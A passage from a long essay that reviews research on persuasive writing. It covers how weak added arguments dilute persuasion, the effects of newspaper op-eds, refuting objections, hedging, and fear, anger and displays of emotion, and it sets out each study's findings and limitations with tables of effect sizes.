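| 3: health check, moderate extras | 3.35 | 3.56 | 4.07 | +0.51 |
| 1a: cultural centre | 3.14 | 3.88 | 4.22 | +0.34 |
| 1b: railway | 2.82 | 3.75 | 3.47 | −0.28 |
| 2: swimming pool | 2.27 | 4.32 | 4.04 | −0.28 |
| 3: health check, weak extras | 1.58 | 3.56 | 3.11 | −0.45 |

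The table orders the results by the strength of the extra arguments. Extra arguments above the midpoint of the strength scale increased persuasion, while those below it reduced persuasion. The differences range from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 13 on a 0–100 scale.

The worked example shows that averaging alone can produce both the gains and the losses. Obermaier and Koch describe the gains as adding and the losses as averaging, but readers need not have switched between the two rules. The losses are evidence against simple adding, unless readers took the weak arguments as reasons *against* the proposal. They could have taken the free cholesterol video that way, since it might make a health check look like a sales promotion. None of the studies recorded what readers were thinking, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

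The groups were also small, between 36 and 62 people for each comparison in the table. The railway result has a 95% margin of error of about 0.31 either way, slightly more than the difference itself. The case for dilution therefore depends more on the agreement between the studies than on any one of them. The weak arguments always came first, so the studies did not test whether they would weaken a message as much at the end, where most writers would put them.

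The participants had little stake in any of the four topics. According to Petty and Cacioppo, such people should be impressed by a larger number of arguments, but in three of the studies weak arguments put them off. These messages were very short, and with only four arguments to read, perhaps even an indifferent reader notices that a new lamp is a poor reason to spend public money.

### Top-ten lists

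Weaver and colleagues tested dilution on real campaigns. They took lists of ten reasons from public bodies and websites and compared each list with a version that kept only the strongest reasons. Participants rated their intentions, or how convincing they found the message, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Message | Readers analysed | Short list | All ten reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit smoking (2 reasons or 10) | 34 smokers | 5.36 | 3.90 |
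| Vote (3 or 10) | 107 students | 6.25 | 5.54 |
| Apply to the University of Michigan (1 or 10) | 223 people online | 4.48 | 4.01 |

The short list did better each time. Another study, on reasons to exercise, measured how much each person enjoys thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Among high scorers, the intention to exercise was 4.99 after three reasons and 3.66 after ten. Among low scorers, it was slightly higher after ten reasons (4.62) than after three (4.21), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's theory better than the German experiments do, because the readers who think most are the ones put off by the weaker reasons.

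People who write such lists don't seem to expect this, apparently because they add up their arguments while readers average them. When Weaver and colleagues asked 51 Michigan students to design the university's advertisement, 83% wanted all ten reasons, the last of which was that you will never run out of coffee houses. In the smoking study, 88% of a separate group preferred the longer list. The researchers had earlier found the same mismatch with scholarships. People designing one thought a $15 book voucher would make a $1,750 tuition credit seem more generous, but people evaluating it found the package less generous than the credit alone.

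These results seem to conflict with Obermaier and Koch's finding that moderately strong arguments helped. The "weaker" reasons to quit smoking scored 5.79 out of 7 for seriousness, compared with 6.61 for the strongest two, and the weaker reasons to exercise scored 5.70 for importance, compared with 6.15. Reasons this good should have helped too. Perhaps readers tire of a list of ten but not of a list of four. Or the effects may be partly due to chance, especially in the smoking study, where a sample of 34 produced a difference of nearly 1.5 points on a 7-point scale. Only about 5–7% of the students invited to the voting and exercise studies took part.

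A recent preprint, *When Less is More*, gives another reason for caution. Its three studies tested whether adding a weak argument to a strong one reduces persuasion, on subjects including legal reasoning and AI regulation. The first found some dilution, and the second failed to replicate it. In the third, a weak argument reduced persuasion when it went against what the reader already believed. Averaging predicts the opposite if everyone scores arguments alike. The result makes sense if opponents treat a bad argument for the other side as a point in their own favour.

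Dilution therefore probably happens, but not reliably, and it depends on how weak the added arguments are, not on length itself. A writer can cut the arguments that most readers would find trivial and keep the merely good ones. Telling them apart is harder, since readers differ. In Obermaier and Koch's example, a young person looking for a partner may find bad breath a stronger reason to stop smoking than the risk of lung cancer in old age.

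### Full-length newspaper op-eds

Most of these messages are short enough to fit on a postcard. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested whether full-length arguments change minds, using five unaltered opinion pieces from newspapers and magazines. The pieces, all libertarian, argued that user fees rather than general taxes should pay for Amtrak (the national passenger railway), that politicians were bullying climate sceptics, that a flat income tax should replace the existing system, that veterans should get vouchers for private health insurance, and that Wall Street benefits the public.

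The researchers recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each person to read one of the op-eds or none, then asked everyone the same questions about all five subjects. They repeated the questions after 10 days and again after 30, without showing the op-eds again. A second experiment used four of the op-eds with 2,181 people whom the researchers called elites, including journalists, congressional staff, academics and bankers.

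| Op-ed | Shift among the general public (7-point scale) | Shift among elites |
|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Climate | 0.43 | not tested |
| Flat tax | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Veterans | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Wall Street | 0.92 | 0.79 |

For the general public, these shifts are equivalent to 7 to 15 points on a 0–100 scale. Only the effect of the veterans piece on elites was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers combined several questions on each subject, the average effect was 0.52 standard deviations for the public and 0.28 for elites, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects the original figures. Each op-ed had little or no effect on opinions about the other subjects, so readers were responding to its particular argument rather than becoming more libertarian in general.

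About half of the effect remained after 10 days, and there was little further decline by day 30. Coppock and colleagues had expected a steadier decline. They suggest that an op-ed at first both brings certain considerations to mind and gives people new information, but that only the information lasts. The experiment didn't test this directly, but Petty and Cacioppo would expect a lasting effect in people who had thought about the arguments. Chaiken had also found that, after about 10 days, opinion change persisted more among students persuaded by the arguments than among those persuaded by the speaker's likability.

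The op-eds also persuaded people who were not already sympathetic. On Mechanical Turk, Republicans moved toward the author's position by an average of 0.88 points and Democrats by 0.58. Republicans moved more, but the movement in both parties contradicts the idea that political opponents simply ignore a long argument.

The experiment does not show that the op-eds persuaded people because they were long, and Coppock and colleagues say they can't tell which feature changed people's minds. Nobody read a two-sentence summary of the same op-eds, and a summary might have done almost as well. Experiments with AI persuaders come closer to such a comparison because they can limit the length of messages or the number of factual claims in them. The op-eds also weren't especially nuanced. One was titled "Blow Up the Tax Code and Start Over", and none came with a reply from the other side. They were long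 only by the standards of persuasion research. Mechanical Turk readers spent an average of two to four minutes on each, enough for roughly 500 to 1,000 words.

Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank whose scholars wrote most of the op-eds. Cato also paid the participants, but it agreed in advance to let the researchers publish whatever they found. The researchers preregistered most of their analyses.

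The more important limitation is that participants had to look at an op-ed they might otherwise have skipped. Coppock and colleagues therefore say their estimates may be an upper bound on the effect of an op-ed that people come across in a newspaper. They also estimate that even a very successful op-ed reaches only about 0.2% of American adults. If a tenth of those readers changed their minds, national opinion would move by 0.02 percentage points.

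## Nuance, opposing arguments and hedging

The newspaper op-eds each argued for one side. A more careful author would have mentioned opposing arguments, admitted where the evidence is weak and hedged the less certain claims. Researchers have mostly tested these habits one at a time and found that some make writing more persuasive, although many writers assume they all make it less so.

### One argument in three versions

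A short argument for charging cars to enter a city centre could treat the main objection in three ways.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| One-sided | The city should charge cars for entering the centre. Fewer cars would mean cleaner air and faster buses. |
| Two-sided, non-refutational | The same, followed by: Some shopkeepers fear that they would lose customers. |
| Two-sided, refutational | The same, followed by: Some shopkeepers fear that they would lose customers. But most of their customers come by bus or on foot, and faster buses would bring more of them. |

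Both two-sided versions mention the objection, but only the refutational version answers it. The refutational version is also two and a half times as long as the one-sided version and gives another reason for the charge, so comparing those two doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of nuance.

Meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, have found that messages persuade best when they raise opposing arguments and refute them, and worst when they raise them without refuting them. One-sided messages, which leave out opposing arguments, fall in between. The communication scholar Mike Allen reported this order in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (1991). Allen and colleagues had already found it in an experiment with 17 different messages, *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990), so it does not depend on the wording of a single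 text.

O'Keefe, the critic of Petty and Cacioppo's "strong" arguments, summarised his 1999 meta-analysis in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Messages that answered an objection were more persuasive than one-sided messages (*r* = 0.08, 42 studies), while messages that mentioned an objection without answering it were less persuasive than one-sided ones (*r* = −0.05, 65 studies). If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 0–100 scale, these differences are about 3 points and 2 points. So if a one-sided text raises agreement with the charge from 50 to 54, a text that answers an objection should raise it to about 57, and one that only mentions an objection should raise it to about 52. The averages include advertisements, but the order was the same for non-advertising messages alone.

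Two-sided messages appear to have no effect when those that answer objections are pooled with those that don't. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled all 107 comparisons, with 20,111 participants, and found an average effect of −0.002 because the gains from answered objections and the losses from unanswered ones cancelled out.

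### Why an answer helps

Allen compared two explanations. Under the first, which he derived from Petty and Cacioppo's model, whether a one-sided or two-sided message persuades more should depend on whether the audience already favours the position. Under the second, the discounting hypothesis, people give less weight to a speaker who seems to be hiding the other side, so two-sided messages should generally do better. The results fitted only the second. But discounting can't be the whole explanation, because a writer who admits a problem without answering it is at least as candid as one who answers it, yet loses support.

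O'Keefe has a simpler explanation for the loss, which is that a writer who raises an objection without answering it gives readers a reason to disagree. The damage should depend on whether readers had already thought of the objection. The averaging rule gives a rough estimate. Suppose a neutral reader (0) rates the argument for the charge at 8 and the shopkeepers' objection at −4, with equal weights. Suppose also that a good answer reduces the objection to 0, but the reader still includes it in the average.

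| Reader | One-sided | Objection unanswered | Objection answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not thought of the shopkeepers | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Already had them in mind | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

In this example, Caplan's advice to ignore objections that most of the audience has never heard is correct, because even a good answer leaves a reader who hadn't heard the objection less convinced than silence would. Yet in the experiments, raising and answering objections increased persuasion on average. Perhaps most participants could think of the objections themselves, or perhaps a good answer counts as a further argument, as the point about faster buses does. Silence also works only until someone else raises the objection, which a writer on a contested political question should expect. *How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing, risk perceptions*, a study of marketing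 for genetic tests, describes refutation as a way for a business to "inoculate" customers against what its competitors will tell them.

### Other habits of careful writers

O'Keefe asked more broadly whether arguing responsibly causes people to persuade fewer others, so he collected results on several other practices a conscientious writer might adopt. The last column of the table again assumes a standard deviation of 20 points.

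| Practice | Studies | *r* | Approximate gain on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the overall conclusion instead of leaving it implied | 17 | 0.10 | 4 points |
| Making the conclusion specific instead of general | 18 | 0.10 | 4 points |
| Naming the sources of the evidence | 13 | 0.07 | 3 points |
| Spelling out the premises and supporting information | 18 | 0.14 | 6 points |

Fuller arguments persuaded more on average, even though every premise a writer spells out gives critics one more thing to attack. Fuller arguments also tend to be longer, which suggests that extra words can help when they fill in the reasoning. The messages mostly cited reputable sources, so the result for citing sources may not hold for less reputable ones.

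The results on stating conclusions matter most for nuanced writing. The evidence suggests that authors persuade more people by stating their conclusion than by setting out the considerations on each side and inviting readers to judge for themselves. Authors may leave the conclusion to readers because it feels fairer, or because they expect readers to hold on more firmly to a conclusion they reached on their own. But stating the conclusion helped about equally among more and less educated audiences, and among people who initially supported or opposed it. O'Keefe claims that the basic duties of an honest arguer are at least compatible with persuading people, not that responsible argument always works or that dubious tactics never do.

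### Acknowledging people with strong views

Mengran Xu and Richard Petty tested two-sided messages on people who already disagreed with the position being argued, often for moral reasons. *When people hold morally-based attitudes, two-sided messages can encourage them to consider...* (Young, 2021) describes their first experiments. In two studies, 375 Americans gave their views on gun control and on letting Nazis speak in high schools, and said how far those views had a moral basis. Participants who wanted to keep Nazis out of schools then read a case for letting them speak. One version gave only strong arguments, while the other gave the same arguments but acknowledged that some people might find this "too much" for high school students. Supporters of gun control read messages on that subject that differed in a similar way.

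Everyone then rated how open they were to reconsidering their position. Among people who had read the one-sided message, those with more moral attitudes were less open, but this difference disappeared among people who had read the two-sided message. The benefit of the acknowledgement, relative to the one-sided message, therefore grew as attitudes became more moral. For readers with little moral stake in the question, the acknowledgement might have made no difference, or even reduced their openness.

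In a follow-up study, a two-sided message that mentioned only a weak argument for the other side, such as the complaint that guns are upsettingly noisy, worked no better than a one-sided message. The final study's participants disagreed that people should always wear a mask outside during the COVID-19 pandemic. A two-sided message did more than a one-sided message to increase their openness to more mask-wearing and their stated intention to wear masks more often.

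This pattern isn't limited to moral attitudes. Xu and Petty (2022), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, ran three more studies with 963 participants, mainly on topics that people see as less moral. They measured the strength of an attitude in four ways, including how certain people felt about it. As attitudes became stronger, two-sided messages again became more effective relative to one-sided ones. A preregistered experiment replicated the result, and another found a similar pattern for attitudes that people based on their political identity.

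### Appreciation, and what openness means

Xu and Petty propose that people with strong views appreciate a speaker who acknowledges those views, and that this appreciation makes them more willing to listen. In the 2022 studies, they tested this explanation against the possibility that readers think better of the speaker in general, for example as more knowledgeable or fair. Appreciation accounted for the results better than these evaluations did.

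Part of this evidence comes from mediation analysis, which tests statistically whether one measured variable can account for the relation between two others. It can't rule out that something else increased both appreciation and openness. The study with the feeble gun argument is useful here because the researchers changed the quality of the acknowledgement themselves. Its result is consistent with people needing to feel that the writer has taken them seriously, but also with the silly argument merely annoying them or making the writer look ignorant.

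The more important limitation is that the main outcome was openness, not attitude change. Someone may become more willing to reconsider gun control and still keep the same opinion after doing so. Participants may also have described themselves as open partly to return the writer's courtesy. The intention to wear masks more often is closer to persuasion, but it is one result on one topic, and nobody checked whether participants did so.

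The difference in the outcomes measured may explain the apparent conflict with the meta-analyses. The writer concedes that Nazi speakers might be "too much" for teenagers without answering the objection, and unanswered objections reduce persuasion on average. The same sentence could make opponents more willing to listen and still change their opinions less than a one-sided message would.

The audiences also differ. People who are firmly against something already know why, so a concession gives them no new reason to disagree, as with the reader in the second row of the averaging example. An undecided reader might learn the objection from the writer. This explanation is plausible but untested. Allen found that the audience's initial favourability did not predict which version worked better, which is some evidence against it. However, Xu and Petty measured how morally certain people were of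 their view, which is different from whether they opposed a proposal.

### What hedges do to a writer's credibility

A writer can also be nuanced by admitting uncertainty, without mentioning opponents. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review of research on health messages, distinguishes lexical hedges, such as "might" and "could", from discourse-based hedges, which state a limitation outright, such as a study's small size. Most of the experiments it covers measured trust in the speaker, so they are better evidence of whether hedging damages a writer's reputation than of whether readers accept the claim.

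Stating the limitations of research generally seems to leave trust intact or raise it slightly. In one experiment, students read news articles about cancer research, such as a report on whether lycopene (a pigment in tomatoes) prevents prostate cancer. When the scientist responsible for the research stated its limitations at length, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy, and they considered the scientist no less expert. A repeat of the study in shopping malls found a benefit for the journalist but not for the scientist. One exception involved a scientist who described his own estimate of the prevalence of long COVID, 13%, as "of limited significance". People trusted him less, perhaps because this comes close to withdrawing the estimate.

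Single words mostly don't affect trust either, though their tone sometimes matters. Durik and colleagues, whose work Gretton and Mastroianni review, found that colloquial hedges such as "sort of" gave participants a worse impression of the communicator, but only those who scored lower on scientific reasoning. Professional hedges such as "may" did not have this effect.

Saying that there is "some uncertainty" around a figure can make people trust both the figure and its source slightly less than giving a numerical range does. When people estimated things such as the calories in food, they relied more on advice given as a narrow range than on advice given as a wide range or a single number. Reports that researchers disagree reduce trust more clearly. In one study, conflicting findings on whether red meat causes cancer lowered trust in scientists compared with consistent findings.

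Readers' expectations of science can change how they respond to uncertainty. In one experiment, some participants read that debate and uncertainty are part of science, and others read that science seeks absolute truth, before they all saw climate projections given as ranges. The first group expressed stronger intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways. But telling readers to expect uncertainty does not always help. Participants in Spain who read an uncertain message about a hypothetical flu outbreak trusted the health ministry less than those who read a confident one, even when the uncertain message added that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks.

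Hedging helps most clearly when the writer turns out to be wrong. Batteux and colleagues gave people either a confident or an uncertain message about how well COVID-19 vaccines work, then told them that the vaccines worked less well than the message had suggested. The uncertain message did not reduce trust at first, and the people who had read it lost less trust afterwards. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises earlier research that similarly found that confident speakers seem persuasive at first but lose credibility once people find out they were wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged is more resilient. Experiments that end right after the message will therefore tend to overstate the benefit of confidence, at least for writers who expect the same readers to come back.

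### What hedges do to the claim

Hedges are meant to make readers less confident in a claim, and they can do this without reducing trust in the writer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how hedges affected acceptance in a joint task where people could accept or reject an AI partner's statements. In one condition, the researchers added hedges to all the wrong statements and none of the correct ones. People accepted 34% of the wrong statements in this condition, compared with 59% without hedges. Acceptance of correct statements hardly differed (74% and 79%).

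In another condition, the AI system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, and about three in ten of them were on correct statements. People accepted 49% of those statements, compared with 87% of correct statements without a hedge. The differences in this condition were not statistically significant, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A joint task also differs from an argument about abortion or taxes, where people have opinions to defend. Still, the results suggest that a well-placed hedge mainly affects the statement it belongs to. Writers who add "perhaps" to every sentence out of habit weaken even the claims they are sure of.

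### Hedges, stories and emotions in 17,000 arguments

*Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) examines hedges, personal stories and emotions in two collections of real arguments. One contains about 5,300 arguments of at most 36 words, written at debating events. Each argument's quality score is the share of its 15 to 17 judges who said a friend preparing a speech should use it as it stood. The other collection contains 11,567 comments from the forum ChangeMyView, in pairs that reply to the same poster. One comment in each pair had earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view.

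The researchers counted hedges with a word list and trained language models to detect stories and emotions. The table gives some of their results for each feature considered separately. A figure above 1 in the last column means better odds of a delta.

| Feature | Change in quality score (0–1) | Odds ratio for a delta |
|---|---|---|
| One more hedge | −0.011 | 1.03 |
| Personal story | −0.182 | 1.15 |
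| Fear | +0.056 | 1.31 |
| Disgust | −0.031 | 0.75 |
| Guilt or shame | −0.139 | 0.64 |

All of these results are statistically significant, but they explain very little of why some arguments succeed. If a comment has a 50% chance of earning a delta, one more hedge raises that chance to 50.7%, and a personal story raises it to 53.4%. The best combination of features accounted for only about 4% of the variation in quality scores. The corresponding statistic for deltas was 1.4%, though the two are not strictly comparable.

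Hedges thus went with slightly lower ratings in the debating collection and slightly more changed minds on the forum. The difference could be real, since a judge looking for a line to use in a speech may hear "I think" as weakness, while a person whose own view is under discussion may hear it as courtesy. However, the forum result is for the total number of hedges in a comment. Longer comments contain more hedges and also win more deltas, so length may explain the result. The word list is also crude. For example, it counts the "should" in "I should have a right to decide" as a hedge, though the writer does not sound tentative.

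The figures for stories also need care, because organisers had asked the debaters to keep their arguments impersonal and the software found stories in only 45 of the 5,300. When the researchers allowed the features to influence each other in the model, stories were associated with *higher* quality scores. The results for emotions were more consistent across the two collections. From reading examples, Quensel and colleagues suspect that disgust and guilt usually appear in attacks on the other person or their position ("that thinking is very dumb"), while fear and sadness appeal to concerns that everyone shares. But all of these results are correlations, and people may use insults when they have already run out of good arguments.

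### Which kinds of nuance to keep

The evidence is strongest for answering objections and weakest for hedging, where researchers have measured trust far more often than agreement. It suggests that someone revising the case for the congestion charge should keep most of the nuance but state the conclusion plainly. "Perhaps the city should consider some form of charge" is probably the worst sentence to include, because it makes the conclusion both uncertain and vague. The shopkeepers' objection should stay if the writer can answer it. If the writer has no good answer, mentioning the objection will probably lose some support among undecided readers, and an honest writer may have to accept that. Committed opponents may at least be more willing to think about the charge if the writer acknowledges their view respectfully. A writer who estimates that traffic would fall by 10 to 15% admits uncertainty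 with little loss of credibility, and will look better than one who confidently predicted 15% if the true figure turns out to be 11%.

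## Emotional language and displays of emotion

People call several kinds of message emotional, but their effects can differ. In an argument for a congestion charge, "Exhaust fumes are scarring your children's lungs" is meant to frighten the reader, while "I was in tears walking my son to school along that road" shows what the writer feels. "The council's disgraceful, poisonous traffic policy" uses intense words but may not do either. A dry table of asthma deaths can badly frighten parents even if a stranger's tears leave them unmoved.

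Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov (2026), in *Emotions on Our Screens*, distinguish expressed emotion from emotional wording. "This policy should make people very afraid" contains an emotional word but, unlike "I am very afraid of this policy," doesn't report the speaker's own feelings. The studies of sharing and moral-emotional words measured wording, so they are weak evidence about how readers respond to a person who seems upset.

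### How emotion could help or hurt

Most simply, emotion can help a message by attracting attention, though this makes little difference once someone is reading. Fear can also make readers see their own situation as threatening, so they look for protection, which the message offers. Strong feelings may make readers less critical, so that an angry reader accepts a poor argument they would otherwise have rejected. Readers can also treat a display of emotion as evidence, as when a stranger's distress suggests that something serious is happening, and they may come to feel the same emotion themselves.

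However, readers may distrust a message if they suspect the writer of faking emotion. Readers who feel pushed may also resist it out of reactance, the urge to defend one's freedom to decide. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 33 studies, many of which compared language that threatens this freedom, such as "you must", with milder language. The threatening language caused more reactance (*r* = 0.20, or a *d* of about 0.4) and more anger (*r* = 0.21). The angrier people were, the less the messages persuaded them (*r* = −0.23), although people who disliked the recommendation from the start may have been both angrier and harder to persuade. Messages about what people stood to lose caused no more reactance than messages about what they stood to gain, so warning of a loss seems to provoke less resistance than giving an order.

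A writer can also arouse an emotion they didn't intend. Guilt appeals have a small persuasive effect on average, 0.19 standard deviations in the meta-analysis *When guilt works*. But according to *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021), which pools 26 comparisons, stronger guilt appeals made people angrier (*r* = 0.24) as well as guiltier (*r* = 0.29). How guilty people felt was also unrelated to how much the stronger appeals changed their attitudes or intentions, so guilt may not be what persuades them.

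### Fear appeals

Researchers have tested fear more than any other emotion in persuasion. A fear appeal describes the harm that will come to people who don't follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.29 on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 6 points.

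Some comparison groups received a less frightening message, while others received none. The average therefore mixes the effect of fear with the effect of getting any message, and probably overstates what a writer would gain by making an existing argument scarier.

Fear appeals worked better when they presented the danger as both serious and personal. One breast cancer message told women that one in fourteen of them would develop the disease, and a more personal version added "You also run that risk!" Fear appeals also worked better when they included efficacy statements, which assure people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work. They were more effective for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits, such as exercising, and more effective in audiences with a larger share of women.

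Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals did more harm than good. Leaving out the efficacy statements made the appeals weaker but did not make them backfire. The researchers also found no support for some psychologists' expectation that very frightening messages would fail because people would stop listening or dismiss them.

PsyPost's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* quotes Albarracín, one of the researchers, as saying that the effect is small and that fear appeals are not a panacea. She also said that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change. That is hard to reconcile with a *d* of 0.29 unless change is very rare to begin with, since an effect of that size would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to only about 61%.

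Two further limitations matter for political writing. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether people felt afraid, so the average measures the effect of frightening content, which may not depend on fear itself. Much of the research also concerns health, where readers can protect themselves by following the advice, whereas agreeing with a frightening essay about the national debt doesn't make a reader any safer.

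### Anger and blame

In politics, anger may be more persuasive than fear. *Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025), an unfinished draft, showed Americans different videos and then asked for their views on climate change. One video, meant only to frighten, showed desperate people trapped in California wildfires. Another, meant to anger, also explained that the power company PG&E had started a fire by failing to replace old equipment, and that the government favoured corporations and rarely held them to account. Each video mainly aroused the intended emotion. The anger video strengthened belief in human-caused climate change, support for climate policies (including those that redistribute money), and willingness to eat less meat or fly less. The fear video had no significant effect on any of these.

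However, viewers of the anger video also learned who was to blame, so a calm report of PG&E's negligence might have changed some of the same opinions. The fear video may have failed because it didn't show viewers how to make themselves safer. That explanation would fit Tannenbaum and colleagues' findings on efficacy statements.

An earlier experiment from the same project gives better evidence that emotion can influence opinions without an argument. In November 2024, Algan and colleagues showed a wildfire video to some of a sample of 3,800 Americans, then asked about policies unrelated to fires. The video increased support for trade protection, immigration restrictions and redistribution. It blamed corporate greed and corrupt officials, which might have given viewers a reason to favour redistribution, but it contained no argument for tariffs. Serene landscapes with peaceful music made people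 less pessimistic about trade and immigration but didn't change which policies they supported on either. These findings may not be very useful to a writer, because the negative emotions increased support for some policies the left favours and others the right favours.

Research on terrorism also suggests that anger matters more than fear. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) reports that Eadeh and Lambert reached this conclusion about Islamist threats, though Eadeh warned that other threats might polarise people or have no clear political effect. They studied how people respond to threats rather than how a writer should describe them.

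*Meta-analysis of anger and persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) found that anger helped when the arguments were strong, when the anger was relevant to the subject, and when the message also told people they could do something. Argument strength made an important difference only at lower levels of anger. This is consistent with anger lowering scrutiny, because very angry readers would no longer be checking the arguments. But it doesn't show that intense anger can replace strong arguments, since anger helped when the arguments were strong.

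In a more recent experiment, *Harnessing Anger to Persuade* (2025), telling people that action could work increased their support for a policy. The experiment varied this information separately from the description of the offence, and combining the two brought no additional benefit. An analysis not planned in advance suggested that anger was associated with more support among people who believed the wrongdoers could be punished. This needs a separate test, but it fits the pattern for fear, where people also respond more when they see something they can do.

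Outside these experiments, emotional political content can affect people without changing their opinions. In University of Colorado Boulder's *TikTok doesn't change minds, it changes moods* (2026), the researcher Landgrave describes a study in which people watched political influencers' videos for a week, with no evidence that their political attitudes changed. Landgrave also notes that clips of five or ten seconds leave little room for nuance. *The Power of Politicians' Positive Emotional Appeals* (2025) reports limited evidence that emotional appeals affect voting, despite longstanding concern that politicians use them to win votes.

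### The same argument with more or less emotion

Most of these messages differed in content as well as emotion. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tried to keep the content the same. They collected 250 pairs of arguments from British and German parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and a set written for research. Each pair had one emotional and one calm argument for the same side. The language model GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the calm one to be more emotional. Crowdworkers rated how closely the content of the rewritten arguments matched the originals, and the average was 4.5 out of 5.

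Five people judged which argument in each pair was more convincing. They also judged versions of the pair with one or both arguments rewritten, either before or after seeing the original. Chen and Eger counted emotion as having helped if an emotional argument beat its calm partner but lost after being rewritten to be calmer, and as having hurt if the calmer version did better.

The verdict stayed the same in roughly 54–62% of cases, depending on the collection. In the three collections of parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. On the debate portal, it helped and hurt about equally often (around 18% each). In the collection written for research, which covered subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics needed more factual evidence.

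The researchers conclude that emotion helps more often than it hurts, but the difference is only about 2 percentage points if each collection counts equally. It is positive because three of the five collections come from parliaments. Some verdicts would probably have changed without any change in emotion. All five judges agreed on at most 16% of the comparisons in any collection, and the researchers did not include rewrites that left the emotion unchanged, which would have shown how often a change of wording alone alters a verdict.

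The experiment also combined all emotions into a single measure of intensity. Chen and Eger cite earlier research in which joy and pride made German arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. In the forum data that Quensel and colleagues analysed, fear was associated with more changed minds and disgust with fewer. Adding emotion could therefore make an argument more or less persuasive, depending on the emotion.

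Judging an argument convincing is especially weak evidence of a changed mind here, because both arguments in a pair supported the same conclusion. Someone who opposed that conclusion could say which argument was better without being persuaded by either.

### People who show their own feelings

Andrews and colleagues tested displays of sadness and fear about climate change in six preregistered experiments. In one, participants read a news article quoting a teacher who worried about bringing children into an uncertain world. Some read a version in which the teacher was also so sad, or so afraid, that it was hard to get through the day. They considered this response less appropriate than the plain statement of concern, but still more appropriate than inappropriate.

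In a second experiment, a mother called Patricia Merrill either supported or opposed teaching climate change in schools, and some versions added that thinking about it made her cry. Crying lowered her average score for appropriateness from 67 to 58 out of 100 among participants who agreed with her, and from 38 to 32 among those who disagreed. The drop was no smaller among those who agreed, although the researchers had expected people to be more tolerant of emotion from their own side.

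The evidence that emotional displays look less *authentic* is narrower than the press coverage suggests. A fourth experiment showed the same sad message as a text message, a comment, a post on X or a quotation in the news, and found few consistent differences between these formats. It had no neutral message, so it can't show whether the sadness made Merrill seem less sincere. Only the last two experiments compared a sad display with a neutral one on sincerity, using a screenshot of a TikTok post in which Merrill's face looked either sad or neutral. The table shows how much lower her scores were with the sad face, on a 0–100 scale.

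| Rating of Merrill or her post | When the text was sad | When the text was neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 7.5 points lower | 7 points lower |
| Sincere | 11 points lower | 7 points lower |
| Trustworthy | 6 points lower | 5 points lower |

These differences are modest but similar in both experiments. The faces were still photographs of models posing for a research database, and a video of someone who really was upset might look more sincere. The results also provide little evidence about the effect of a sad sentence in an essay, where readers don't see a face.

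People may have found the sad face insincere without thinking Merrill was trying harder to persuade them than with a neutral face. Some participants wrote comments about "clout" and "virtue signalling", which fit the obvious explanation that they suspected manipulation. But when asked whether Merrill was trying to persuade people, participants gave similar answers for the sad and neutral faces. In the last experiment, either face made her seem more intent on persuading than a post without a face.

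Andrews and colleagues write in the book that they "left open the question of persuasion", although Neuroscience News reported that people found an emotional advocate less persuasive than a calm one. In two of the experiments, participants were also asked about climate change itself. Andrews told the Cornell Chronicle that they were no less worried about it after seeing someone get emotional, and the second experiment found no effect on their willingness to act, for example by signing a petition. In the first experiment, participants were less willing to discuss climate change with a person who had expressed emotion. Showing emotion therefore seems to hurt the speaker but not the cause, at least after a single message. That harm might matter more to a writer who wants the same readers to return.

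Andrews and colleagues did not test anger, which they suggest observers might view more favourably because it signals a readiness to act. Research on anger between people gives some reason to doubt this. In *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) pooled 67 papers with 15,462 participants on how people respond to anger directed at them. The targets of anger made more concessions, but they also thought less of the angry person, including that person's competence, and felt that the situation was less fair. After correcting for studies probably missing from the literature, Wang and colleagues estimated that concessions rose by 0.26 standard deviations and helpful behaviour fell by 0.55. Anger may therefore make people give way without necessarily persuading them, and online readers can leave instead.

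### Which readers respond to emotional arguments

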